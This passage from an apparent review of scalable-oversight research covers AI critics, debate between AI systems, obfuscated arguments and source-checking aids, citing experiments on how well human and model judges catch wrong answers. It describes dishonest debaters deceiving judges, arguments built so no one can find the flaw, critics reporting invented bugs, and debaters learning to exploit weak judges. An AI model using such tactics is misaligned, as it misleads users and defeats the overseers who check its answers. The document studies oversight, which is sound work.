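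Some flaws are also hard to express as a critique. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) notes that real mistakes can be spread across many parts of an answer. A model may also detect that an answer is flawed without being able to describe the flaw. To measure this, Saunders and colleagues had models write pairs of summaries and picked the better one of each pair in two ways. One used the model's own score for whether a summary contained flaws, and the other used its written critiques, with a person judging how serious they were. Choosing by score gave better summaries than choosing by critique, and the difference did not shrink in larger models. The models may have detected flaws that they did not describe, although the scores could also reflect clues such as a careless writer's style.

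Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested the assumption with 32 university graduates, each of whom took part at several stages. At the first stage, participants answered exam questions unaided. At the second, they read two earlier answers to a question, then gave their own answer with reasons, which the study calls a critique. At the third, they also read two of these critiques before answering. On maths questions from China's university entrance exam, accuracy rose from 66% at the first stage to 83% at the second and 91% at the third.

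Much of that rise came from drawing on more people's work. When Wen, Lou and colleagues compared majority votes that took the same total effort, the maths figures were 82%, 87% and 91%. On a civil service exam they were 84%, 85% and 86%, a difference of one or two questions out of 64. In a second experiment, a model wrote both the answers and the critiques, on questions where it outperformed the participants. People who read two of its answers scored 2 to 7 points higher than the model. Adding more layers of the model's self-criticism had an uneven effect, and in three of four cases the last layer lowered people's accuracy.

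### Early experiments with human reviewers

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI also ran the first large test of whether model critiques help people find flaws. Paid reviewers listed every flaw they could find in a summary of some aspect of a text. Half worked alone, and the other half saw eight critiques by a model. The same model had written some of the summaries. People had written the rest, some honestly and some with a deliberate flaw meant to be hard to spot.

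Reviewers who saw a model's critiques listed about 50% more flaws than those who worked alone, and they found the planted flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27%. The people who had planted the flaws judged 71% of the assisted reviewers' criticisms valid, and 73% of the others'. The extra criticisms were therefore not mainly false alarms, though most were minor. Reviewers reworded only 15% of the model critiques they adopted, which could mean that the critiques were good or that reviewers accepted them without checking them carefully.

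The experiment also gave early evidence on whether critics improve along with answerers. Reviewers found no flaws in over 30% of the summaries by the most capable models, compared with less than 15% for the least capable. But the more capable models also wrote more useful critiques of their own summaries, and this ability improved faster than the summaries became harder to criticise. Saunders and colleagues saw no strong reason to think the trend was fundamental. Their models had learned only by imitating human examples, so none had been rewarded for getting an answer past a reviewer.

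Two years later, OpenAI applied the idea to code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model related to GPT-4 and trained to criticise programs. OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT and describe each one, so that the location of the errors was known. They tested each bug on an existing critic and aimed for bugs that it missed at least one time in three. The contractors then rated critiques of the altered code without knowing who or what had written them.

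CriticGPT caught far more of these bugs than human reviewers did, although the reviewers had a median of five years' experience with the programming language and spent about 50 minutes on each review. OpenAI also reports that, more than 60% of the time, people preferred critiques a person wrote with CriticGPT's help to critiques a person wrote alone.

But CriticGPT also reported bugs that did not exist, much more often than people did. OpenAI says its human trainers sometimes marked answers wrongly after reading about an invented bug. The problem is hard to remove because a critic that makes more claims is more likely to name the real bug but also a false one. McAleese and colleagues generated many critiques of each program, scored them, and added a bonus for every passage a critique commented on. Raising the bonus made the critic more thorough but also caused more false alarms. They did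 not know which setting would be best for the people using it.

People working with CriticGPT wrote critiques that were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs. They contributed mostly by rejecting bad comments, which they couldn't have done with a bare verdict. However, they were experienced programmers who could run the code, and a user who can't program would have had little basis for rejecting any comments.

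McAleese and colleagues also ran the critic on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated "flawless", most of which involved no code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person read the critique and rated the answer again, lowering the rating substantially in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters did so only 6% of the time. The comparison probably makes the critic look better than it is, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, and some second raters may have believed a false criticism.

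### Deciding which criticisms to show

In 2025 OpenAI put a successor to CriticGPT into everyday use as a code reviewer. It can read a whole project and run the code, so it catches more serious bugs with fewer false alarms. By October 2025 it was reviewing more than 100,000 code changes a day from outside the company. It is at least a partial exception to the finding in *Comprehension Audits* that no leading company had documented such methods in production.

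Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, explain that they deliberately let the reviewer miss some bugs in order to reduce false alarms, because people stop using a noisy tool. They express the value of showing a comment as

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a programmer needs five minutes to check a critic's comment, a false alarm wastes another ten, and a missed bug wastes an hour. Comments are then worth showing if more than 21% of them are correct. If checking takes 50 minutes, at least 86% have to be correct. A user who finds criticisms hard to check therefore needs a much more reliable critic, but is also less able to tell whether the critic is reliable.

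Programmers changed the code after 53% of the reviewer's comments on human-written code and 46% of its comments on code by Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The reviewer also caught fewer of the known bugs in Codex's code, especially when it had little time to think. The reviewer and Codex are the same underlying model, so shared blind spots are one possible cause. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk and warn that teams could treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

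### A critic and a weaker judge

In these experiments, the people checking the answers could often have checked them alone. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) examines when a critic helps a judge that is weaker than the answerer. The answerer solves a problem, then a critic, a second copy of the same model, reads the solution and agrees or disagrees with it. Both argue their case over two rounds, and a weaker model decides whether the solution is right. The critic chooses which side to take, whereas some debates assign each participant a position.

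The test used 976 programming problems with hidden tests and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, both chosen because a computer can check the answers. In each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, the solver sees a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, works out the rule and applies it to a new grid. The judge saw the full problem and solution, so the critic could not help merely by revealing information the judge couldn't see.

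Elasky and colleagues compared the full exchange with consultancy, in which the answerer defends its solution and there is no critic. They also tried two shorter versions. In one, the judge saw only the solution, and in the other it also saw the critic's opening statement.

They scored judges by macro-F1 instead of accuracy. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are right and a judge accepts all of them. Its accuracy is 75%, although it has caught no errors. The F1 score for a class of answers is

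F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

For the class "right", this judge has 75 hits, 25 false alarms and no misses, which gives an F1 of 0.86. For the class "wrong", it has no hits, so its F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the average of the two, or 0.43. Gains in the table are in points on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Answerer and critic / judge | Problems | Gain from full exchange, compared with consultancy | Gain from one critique, compared with solution alone |
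|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | +18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | +17.7 |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) | −1.6 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) | +2.3 (not significant) |

The gains came mostly from judges accepting fewer wrong solutions than they did under consultancy. With the larger Qwen pair, the published error counts imply that the false acceptance rate fell from about 61% to 33%. With the Opus pair, the rate fell from about 70% to 47%, but that judge had accepted only about 41% of wrong solutions when it saw the solution without any argument. On its own, Opus 4.5 was too sceptical and also rejected many right solutions that it could not have found itself, and it judged better overall with the critic.

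The critic's opening statement helped the judge nearly as much as the full exchange. In the three pairs that benefited, the judge reached the same verdict with one critique as with the whole exchange on 94% to 99% of problems. This is probably because the judge can use the critique to find the part of the answer to check. Once the judge has traced the program on the suspect input, or compared the suspect cells of the grid, further argument adds little. The later rounds changed many of the Qwen3-4B judge's verdicts, 104 from rejection to acceptance and 28 from acceptance to rejection, but did not improve its score.

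Extra text alone doesn't explain the gains. On the programming problems, Elasky and colleagues gave the two Qwen judges a second answerer instead of a critic, and this answerer defended its own solution. The larger judge's score did not change significantly, and the smaller judge's score fell by 5.6 points.

### Why critics helped some judges and not others

Elasky and colleagues conclude that the critic must be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and that the judge must check whether the critique is correct rather than just summarise it.

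They compared the critic's decisions to agree or disagree with a solution against the judge's verdicts when it saw only the solution. The critic was clearly better in the three pairs that benefited, only 0.7 points better in the smaller Qwen pair, and slightly worse in the gpt-oss pair. The critic solved more problems than the judge in all five pairs, so that advantage did not predict which pairs would benefit.

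Results with a different judge support this account. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the 122B model, the judge's score when it saw only the solution rose from 66 to 80. Its score with one critique stayed at 85, and the gain from the full exchange shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. A simpler prompt also cut the original judge's gain, from 14.0 points to 7.3, because its score without a critic rose.

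A critic that is weaker than its reader can still be useful if the reader can tell which criticisms to ignore. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), a model that solved 40% of 60 problems from two years of the AIME, an American maths competition, criticised the work of a model that solved 71.67%. After revising its answers, the stronger model solved 75%, or two more problems. The woman with the medicines could also pass a critique back to the first assistant and ask it to reconsider. Its second answer might be better, but she would have to take it on trust.

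Requiring the judge to verify the critique matters because a judge could also improve its score by copying every verdict of a better critic. In the three successful pairs, the judges scored within 3 points of the critic, as they would have if they had copied it. The scores alone therefore can't show whether the judges checked the critiques or just trusted the critic instead of the answerer.

Elasky and colleagues had another model, Claude Opus, read the judges' written reasoning and record whether the judge had done work of its own, such as tracing the program or building a counterexample. The table shows how often Claude Opus found such work in the reasoning for correct verdicts.

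| Judge | Consultancy | One critique | Full exchange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88% | 100% | 91% |
| Opus 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 82% | 16% | 31% |
| Qwen3-4B | 67% | 25% | 53% |

One of the programming problems asks for a tree, a diagram of points that branch downwards, in which the branch sizes add up to a required total. A branch is a point together with everything below it. With three points, the smallest possible total is 5, from one point with two others directly beneath it (3 + 1 + 1). The answerer's program treated totals of 3 and 4 as possible. When the Qwen3.5-35B judge saw only the program, it reran the examples supplied with the problem and accepted the program. When it also saw the critic's objection that the lower limit was wrong, it calculated the limit itself, made up a test that neither the answerer nor the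 critic had tried, and found the error.

By contrast, the gpt-oss-20B judge wrongly rejected a similar objection. A program printed 4 for the input 0 when it should have printed 1. The critic identified the input but misreported the program's output. The judge replied with a table of checks that wrongly showed the program having a special rule for 0, and it accepted the program with 99% confidence.

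With a critic present, this judge scored about the same but did its own checking far less often. It accepted about 42% of wrong solutions both under consultancy and in the full exchange, so comparing false acceptance rates would have shown no harm. But the judge now relied more on what the other models said, so a worse critic could have done more damage.

### How firm the two conditions are

Elasky and colleagues present the two conditions as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs. In every pair the conditions either both held or both failed, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. No pair combined a superior critic with a judge that believes whatever it hears. Such a judge would probably score well until the critic made a mistake. If so, verification is needed less to produce the gain than to protect against the critic's mistakes. The three pairs that benefited were also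 the most capable, so general ability might explain both the gains and the checking. For the two pairs without a significant gain, the data rule out only improvements larger than about 3 to 5 points.

A direct test would use a critic that lies, and this study did not include one. Its critics did make honest mistakes, though. In about 240 full exchanges on the puzzles, the critics objected to a correct solution three times, and the judges rejected only one correct solution. The judges must therefore have overruled a mistaken critic at least twice, which is encouraging but very little evidence. The checking rates are also uncertain, because they depend on one model's reading of the judges' reasoning and no person has verified a sample.

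The judges were all models, and people may behave differently. *Confirmation bias* (2025) reports two studies of human evaluators who knew that a model was usually but not always right. The simple oversight methods in these studies gave no overall advantage, although seeing arguments for both answers helped people when the model was wrong. In one study, people became more confident in the model's answers after researching them online, even when the answers were wrong, so being able to check an answer is evidently not enough if people look for confirmation.

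Code and logic puzzles also don't represent most of what people ask. In trial runs on maths problems, the critics sometimes endorsed a final number without testing the step it depended on. In earlier experiments, Elasky and Nakasako found debate worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions, largely because judges accepted plausible arguments when both participants were wrong. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later summary that adds maths, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report gains for the same three pairs and describe a minimum level of ability that the judge needs. If this minimum applies to people too, critics would be least helpful to users who know the least about the subject.

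The critics raised fewer false objections on the kind of problem where those objections were easier to expose. They wrongly objected to a correct solution in at most 1.7% of the puzzles, where every proposed rule has to fit several visible examples. On the programming problems the rate was between 3.0% and 10.7%, because a false account of what a program does can convince a reader who doesn't run it. The woman would find a false account of how two medicines interact at least as hard to detect.

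## Debate between two AI systems

A user who can't tell whether a critic's objection is sound may want to see the answerer's reply. A debate adds that reply and any further exchange between the two systems. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate mainly as a way to train AI systems on questions that people cannot judge directly. After training, the system would normally answer without a debate, having learned that lies lose debates. A user can also stage a debate about a single answer. Most of the experiments below tested something close to this, using debaters that had not been trained to debate.

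### Why honesty should win

In the simplest version, two systems see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, and then a person decides which gave more true and useful information. Only one can win, so each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate has narrowed to one point that is easy to settle, so the judge doesn't have to compare everything about the two places.

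In a debate about the two medicines, one system might tell the woman that they are safe together. The other system objects that one medicine slows the breakdown of the other. The first system replies that the effect is negligible at normal doses, and the second quotes a warning from the leaflet. If all goes well, she only has to check whether the leaflet contains that warning.

The proposal depends on the claim that in such a game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to make every statement fit with the others and with the facts, while the opponent can attack only the weakest one. Irving and colleagues therefore want judges to rule against a liar for a single exposed flaw, even if the liar's other points sounded good. In competitive debating, by contrast, speakers lose credit for leaving any argument unanswered.

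Neither system has to defend a falsehood, and both may give the same answer. But if both have the same mistaken belief about the medicines, they will agree and the woman will hear no objection. The debaters also need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger one might tell lies that its opponent cannot refute. The easiest way to match them is to use two copies of one model, but two copies are especially likely to share mistakes.

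Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier that saw only six pixels of each image. When those pixels were chosen at random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two programs took turns revealing pixels, an honest one arguing for the right digit and a dishonest one arguing for a wrong digit. Neither could falsify a pixel, but the dishonest program could choose misleading ones. The judge decided for the honest program on 88.9% of images when the dishonest program had to name its digit at the start, but on only 74.4% when it could change its digit during the game.

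### The complexity result

Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about how much a limited judge can learn from a debate. They replaced the human judge with a computer program whose running time grows only moderately (polynomially) with the length of the question. Alone, this judge can settle only questions it can solve quickly. If a single AI shows it an answer with evidence, it can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but quick to check. With a long enough debate, it can settle every problem in a much larger class called PSPACE, which contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long the calculation takes.

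Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate how many prime numbers there are up to 1,000. There are 168, but Alice says there are 170. She must also say how many are in each half of the range. If she correctly gives 95 for the numbers up to 500, she has to claim 75 for the rest, where there are really 73. Bob disputes the upper half, Alice splits it again, and after about ten rounds they are arguing about a single number. The judge does a few additions and checks whether that number is prime. For a trillion numbers, the debate would take about 40 rounds.

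The theorem assumes that both debaters play perfectly and have unlimited computing power, so Bob always knows which half contains the lie. It also assumes that the judge makes no mistake on the last small step. Irving and colleagues warn that people may make mistakes on that step because they tend to judge an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. A clever liar could then steer the debate towards a point that the judge will get wrong.

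### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

The assumption of unlimited computing power turned out to matter in practice. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debates in which people served as the debaters and the judges, including debates about physics problems. They found ways to counter several dishonest tactics, such as giving evasive answers or changing the meaning of a word between rounds. They had no remedy for what they call obfuscated arguments. These are long arguments for a false conclusion in which both debaters know that a step is wrong but neither can find it.

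In one example, a 600-digit number *N* is the product of two large primes. A quick test can show that *N* is not prime without revealing its factors, which may be too hard for either debater to find. A dishonest debater claims that *N* is prime, divides the possible factors up to the square root of *N* into ten ranges, and says that none of the ranges contains a factor. The honest debater knows that exactly one of these ten claims is false but not which one. If he picks a range at random, he will be wrong nine times out of ten. Even if he picks the range that contains a factor, his opponent can divide that range into ten again.

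A judge who rejects every long argument that one side calls flawed will also reject some honest arguments that are long and depend on every step. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, all of which must hold, and exactly one is wrong. A judge who checks 50 steps at random has a 5% chance of finding the mistake. If the argument is sound, a dishonest opponent can still claim that it contains an error and say he can't find it. In both cases, the judge will probably see 50 correct steps and hear one debater say that the mistake is elsewhere.

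Barnes and Christiano think the example about factors would not fool anyone for long, because a judge could learn to distrust that kind of argument. But as far as they could tell, a debater could build a less conspicuous version for every physics question they studied. The debater picks a supporting claim that is probably true if the answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that this claim implies the answer, then supports the claim in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending a true claim or has enough unchallenged false claims to support the wrong answer.

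Barnes and Christiano conclude that judges may be able to trust an argument only if random checks would expose its flaws. The argument has to be short, or still hold if a few steps are wrong. Much of what experts know can't be argued this way. A pharmacist may recognise a dangerous drug combination from experience, yet be unable to give a short argument whose every step a layperson could check. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a similar problem for AI, whose own reasoning may be short even when the version a person could check is too long to write out.

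### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a game in which the opponent doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, divides its argument into smaller claims, and the other, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover then chooses a claim whose probability it thinks is wrong, says whether it is too high or too low, and divides that claim further. At the end, a person judges one small claim. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but the prover loses the same amount if it named the wrong direction.

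In the example of the ten ranges, the estimator can give each claim a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so it will most likely pick a range without it. The estimator's estimate is then off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover repeats the trick in the next round, the error is at most 1 point. A prover that can't locate the flaw in its own argument therefore gains very little from that argument.

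Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without using much more computing power than the prover does. An honest prover can also win, but only with an argument that is stable. Let *ε* be the highest probability that any single supporting claim is wrong. An argument is stable with parameter *ρ* if

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε

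Suppose two-thirds of studies find that a drug works. To overturn that majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all the studies, would have to be wrong. If each favourable study has a 25% chance of being wrong, then in the worst case the majority is certain to be overturned, so *ρ* is 4. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all hold has a *ρ* of 1,000, because in the worst case an error rate of 0.1% per step guarantees a mistake somewhere.

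If the prover can't find a stable argument, it loses even when its conclusion is right. Brown-Cohen and colleagues defend this as erring on the side of safety, because the game provides no way to distinguish true conclusions from false ones when the arguments for them are unstable. But a user would get no support for some correct answers. The claim that two medicines are safe together may be one such answer, since a single overlooked interaction would make it false.

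The proof also requires the honest prover to know the truth of every claim it puts forward, and the person to judge the last one correctly. Each claim has to divide into only a few parts, because the computation the estimator needs grows exponentially with their number. The reward for honesty may also be small. The theorem guarantees an honest prover at least 1/ρ^(d+1) of the largest single reward, where *d* is the number of times the argument is divided. With *ρ* at 4 and three divisions, this is 1/256, so training would have to learn from a weak signal. Chen, Li and Xun found and corrected an error in the definition of stability used in the theorem's first version. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) continues work on the theory by analysing how much human judging debate requires.

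### Debates about texts the judge has not read

The early experiments hid a text from the judge so that the debaters would know more than the judge did. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard questions about science fiction stories from QuALITY, each with one right and one wrong answer. The 19 participants were all at New York University, and 12 of them were on its student debate team. Debaters had read the story and could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. Judges had not read it, but they could ask questions and chose when to end the debate.

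Judges reached the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debates were also shorter and revealed only 3.5% of the story on average. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time, while judges of debates chose the wrong answer 16% of the time. In about half of the failed consultancies, the judge never got the decisive evidence from the dishonest consultant. In 46% of the failed debates, the honest debater overlooked useful evidence that a more skilled debater might have found.

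Debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 was both debater and consultant. One reason is that GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers, so judges had little need for an opponent to point out the errors. Judges chose correctly 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer, and only 74% when it argued for the right one.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment with stronger models and used both people and models as judges. The researchers made the debaters more persuasive by generating up to 16 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model scored as most likely to convince a judge. The table compares the two studies.

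| Debaters or consultant | Judges | Judges alone | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | Models | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues also found that model judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants became more persuasive. As debaters became more persuasive, they improved more at defending right answers than wrong ones. Irving and colleagues had hoped for this pattern, in which the same judge becomes more accurate as both debaters grow stronger.

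These results depend heavily on the hidden text. The quotations gave judges facts they could not otherwise learn, and software verified that the quotations were real. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested whether debate also helps when the judge sees everything the debaters see but is less capable. It used 128 questions from each of nine sets. Three sets were about articles that only the debaters could read. The other six covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, with nothing hidden from the judge.

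Debate beat consultancy on all nine tasks. When the questions were about an article the judge couldn't see, debate also beat letting the judge answer alone, although judges did even better when they could read the article themselves. On the other questions, debate had little or no advantage over letting a weaker judge answer alone. Kenton and colleagues say consultancy is probably easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time.

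In the same study, a model could also choose which side to argue for, which is closer to what a user faces. When the model argued alone, judges believed it equally often whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When an opponent argued for the other side, judges were slightly less likely to accept the model's choice if it was right and much less likely if it was wrong. The judges were all models that are now old.

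The woman with the two medicines hasn't read the guideline and has no training in pharmacology. A debater could quote the guideline to her, but evidence from Kenton and colleagues suggests that debate helps a judge who lacks ability much less than one who lacks a text.

### Debates about contested and unfamiliar facts

People also bring their own beliefs to a debate, a factor that the questions about obscure stories had excluded. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views on the disease and half were sceptical. Participants judged whether each claim was true, questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and then judged the claim again. The models had reference sources to cite.

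Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 debates and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% over 448 consultancies. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points both for people with mainstream views and for sceptics. Consultancy lowered the accuracy of people with mainstream views from 63% to 56% but raised that of sceptics from 59% to 64%, so for sceptics the advantage of debate over consultancy was not statistically significant.

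Judging by the published counts, people accepted the wrong answer 63% of the time when a lone consultant argued for it and 30% of the time after a debate. Their confidence was also more realistic after debates, though still poor. Their Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome, was 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Lower is better, and saying "50%" every time would score 0.25.

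Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) provide the most recent evidence in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They chose ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as exoplanets and mirror-image molecules, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. One pair was about US policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The true statement was that the United States banned them, and the false one was that it funded research into them and later concluded they weren't viable.

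Five experiments produced 507 human judgments. In the main experiment, 92 people chose between two statements, read a debate about them and chose again. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, with three turns of at most 100 words each. Readers could not ask questions and were told not to look anything up.

Accuracy among debate readers rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen people switched from the wrong statement to the right one, and four switched the other way. In a separate group of 80 people who questioned a single consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a scale of 100. Debate readers' confidence also rose, from 58 to 68, which was about ten points higher than their final accuracy.

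The improvement after debate is statistically significant, but the starting score was below the 50% expected from guessing. With only 92 people, the final score of 57.6% is compatible with a true accuracy of about 47% to 67%, so it may be no better than guessing. The difference between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance, given the size of the groups.

In two of the other experiments, people also read a debate and gave a second judgment before discussing the question with others. Including them strengthens the case and brings the total to 324 readers, whose accuracy rose from 48% to 59%. That is clearly better than chance, but the gain is about 10 points instead of 16.

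Readers who started with a mistaken view of the whole subject, such as thinking that nobody had built a reliable supersonic aircraft, improved from 20% to 44% accuracy. Carro and colleagues tested another 89 people to see whether what they learned carried over to a different question on the same subject. Accuracy on the new question was 58.4%, not significantly better than chance.

Combining several readers' judgments helped more. Carro and colleagues formed hypothetical groups of three readers and weighted each vote by the reader's confidence. These groups chose correctly 65.3% of the time, up from 45.8% before the debate. Group discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% just before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

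### Handing the judging to a model

Reading a debate takes effort, so a user may want another model to read it and report who won. Carro and colleagues gave their debates to several models that score below Claude Opus 4.5 on general benchmarks.

| Judge | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
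| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a very small model, were statistically significant. Carro and colleagues think the models had probably seen most of these facts in training, so they had little to learn from a debate. They could still lose accuracy if a persuasive argument for a false claim led them to change a correct answer. The model judges in the study by Khan and colleagues had never seen the relevant story, and they gained 28 points.

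Most of these models were far more accurate before any debate than people were after one. A user who wanted only the best chance of a right answer to such questions would do better to ask GPT-5.2 directly than to read the debate herself. But that would be a second opinion, with the usual risk that both models make the same mistake. If GPT-5.2 judges a debate for her, she again gets only a verdict, without reading the arguments that might have let her check something herself.

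The advantage might also disappear on the questions that matter most, those that only the strongest model can answer. These judges did well on facts that many sources report. On harder questions, a weaker judge would have to rely on the debate, which gave most of these judges little help. Debaters may also learn to exploit a model judge's weaknesses. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and others in which training against a weaker model judge improved the debaters' accuracy in mathematics but also taught them to exploit the judge.

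Using several copies of one model as a jury doesn't solve the problem. Carro and colleagues instructed some copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to start from a true view of the subject and others from a false one, then had them deliberate in threes. Outnumbered judges who had started from the true view gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time, while those who had started from the false view gave up a wrong answer 17.7% of the time. The pattern reversed in panels of different models, where outnumbered judges gave up right answers 18.7% of the time and wrong answers 25.8% of the time. These judges also had different invented personalities, which may explain some of the change.

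A user can keep more of the judgment for herself by asking a model which statement in the debate the outcome depends on, and then checking that statement. This would reduce the debate to something like a critique, but she might lose little, since Elasky and colleagues found that the first critique gave their judges nearly all the benefit of a full exchange.

### What a verdict near 58% is worth

Suppose a user acts on her reading of a debate, and that she is right with probability *p*. She gains *g* if she is right and loses *c* if she is wrong. Acting is worthwhile on average if

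c / g < p / (1 − p)

At 58% accuracy, relying on the answer is worthwhile on average only if the possible loss is at most 1.4 times the possible gain. The limit rises to 2.3 times at the 70% that Rahman and colleagues found, and to about 7 times at the 88% from Khan and colleagues. A dangerous combination of medicines is surely more than 1.4 times as bad as going without an over-the-counter remedy for a day.

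This calculation assumes that the user has no other evidence. In the experiments, each side was equally likely to be right, but people mostly consult assistants that are right much more often than not. The table shows how far a debate should change a user's mind if the answerer is right 95% of the time and the user judges debates about right and wrong answers equally well.

| Accuracy of the user's verdict | Chance the answer is right if she accepts it | Chance the answer is right if she rejects it |
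|---|---|---|
| 58% | 96% | 93% |
| 70% | 98% | 89% |
| 88% | 99% | 72% |

At 58% accuracy, the debate hardly matters. If the woman is convinced that the assistant was wrong about her medicines, the assistant is still 93% likely to have been right. If she rejected every answer that lost its debate, she would reject 42% of the correct ones.

The study by Rahman and colleagues shows the same drawback. When the lone consultant argued for the right answer, people reached that answer 84% of the time, compared with 70% after a debate. If people kept trusting a lone consultant as much, debate would serve them better only if the consultant was right less than about 70% of the time. Debate is therefore more attractive against a system that may be deliberately misleading the user than against one that makes occasional honest mistakes.

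A user can improve her odds of being right by acting only when a debate leaves her very sure. Carro and colleagues found that, in a larger pool of readers, judgments made with a confidence of at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but only 28% of judgments were that confident.

However, a user can probably do better than 58% with the help of debate. The people Carro and colleagues tested read six short statements about an unfamiliar subject and could not question the debaters or consult a source. The woman can ask either system where its evidence comes from and check the leaflet.

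## Source checking

The leaflet in the medicine box can help the woman settle a debate because neither AI system wrote it. A source-checking aid compares an answer with outside material of this kind. It splits the answer into claims, searches the web or a set of documents for evidence on each one, and selects passages that support or contradict it. Some aids then reason from the passages to a verdict. The user may see the passages, the verdict or both.

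Suppose the first assistant told the woman that a clinical guideline covers both her medicines and allows them together. The aid should treat this as two claims, because the guideline might cover both medicines but advise against combining them. Splitting a statement can also change its meaning. If the assistant had added "at low doses" and the aid dropped those words, the aid would check a broader claim than the assistant made.

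If the checking AI shows a reviewer only a verdict, she has to trust its reading of sources she hasn't seen. If it also quotes the relevant passage, she can judge the wording herself, but she still has to trust that the quotation is genuine, that the AI didn't leave out a more important passage, and that the source is correct. Ordinary software can check whether the quoted words appear in the source, but not the other two.

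### Passages or verdicts

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind built an aid that performs all these steps and tested how much of its output people should see (*Human-AI Complementarity*, 2025). They used 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's assistant Gemini had given to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained fact-checkers rated each sentence as accurate or inaccurate, and the majority rating counted as correct.

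The aid checked each sentence 50 times, discarded badly formatted attempts and took the most common verdict. It used the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict as its confidence. It judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly. People recruited online, who could search the web, judged 75.1% correctly individually and 80.6% by majority vote.

On 280 of the sentences, no more than 62% of the aid's attempts agreed with each other. On these sentences, the aid was right 60.5% of the time, while the majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues then recruited ten groups of about 70 people each. One group worked alone, and each of the others saw a different selection from the aid's output. The table gives individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences for three of the groups.

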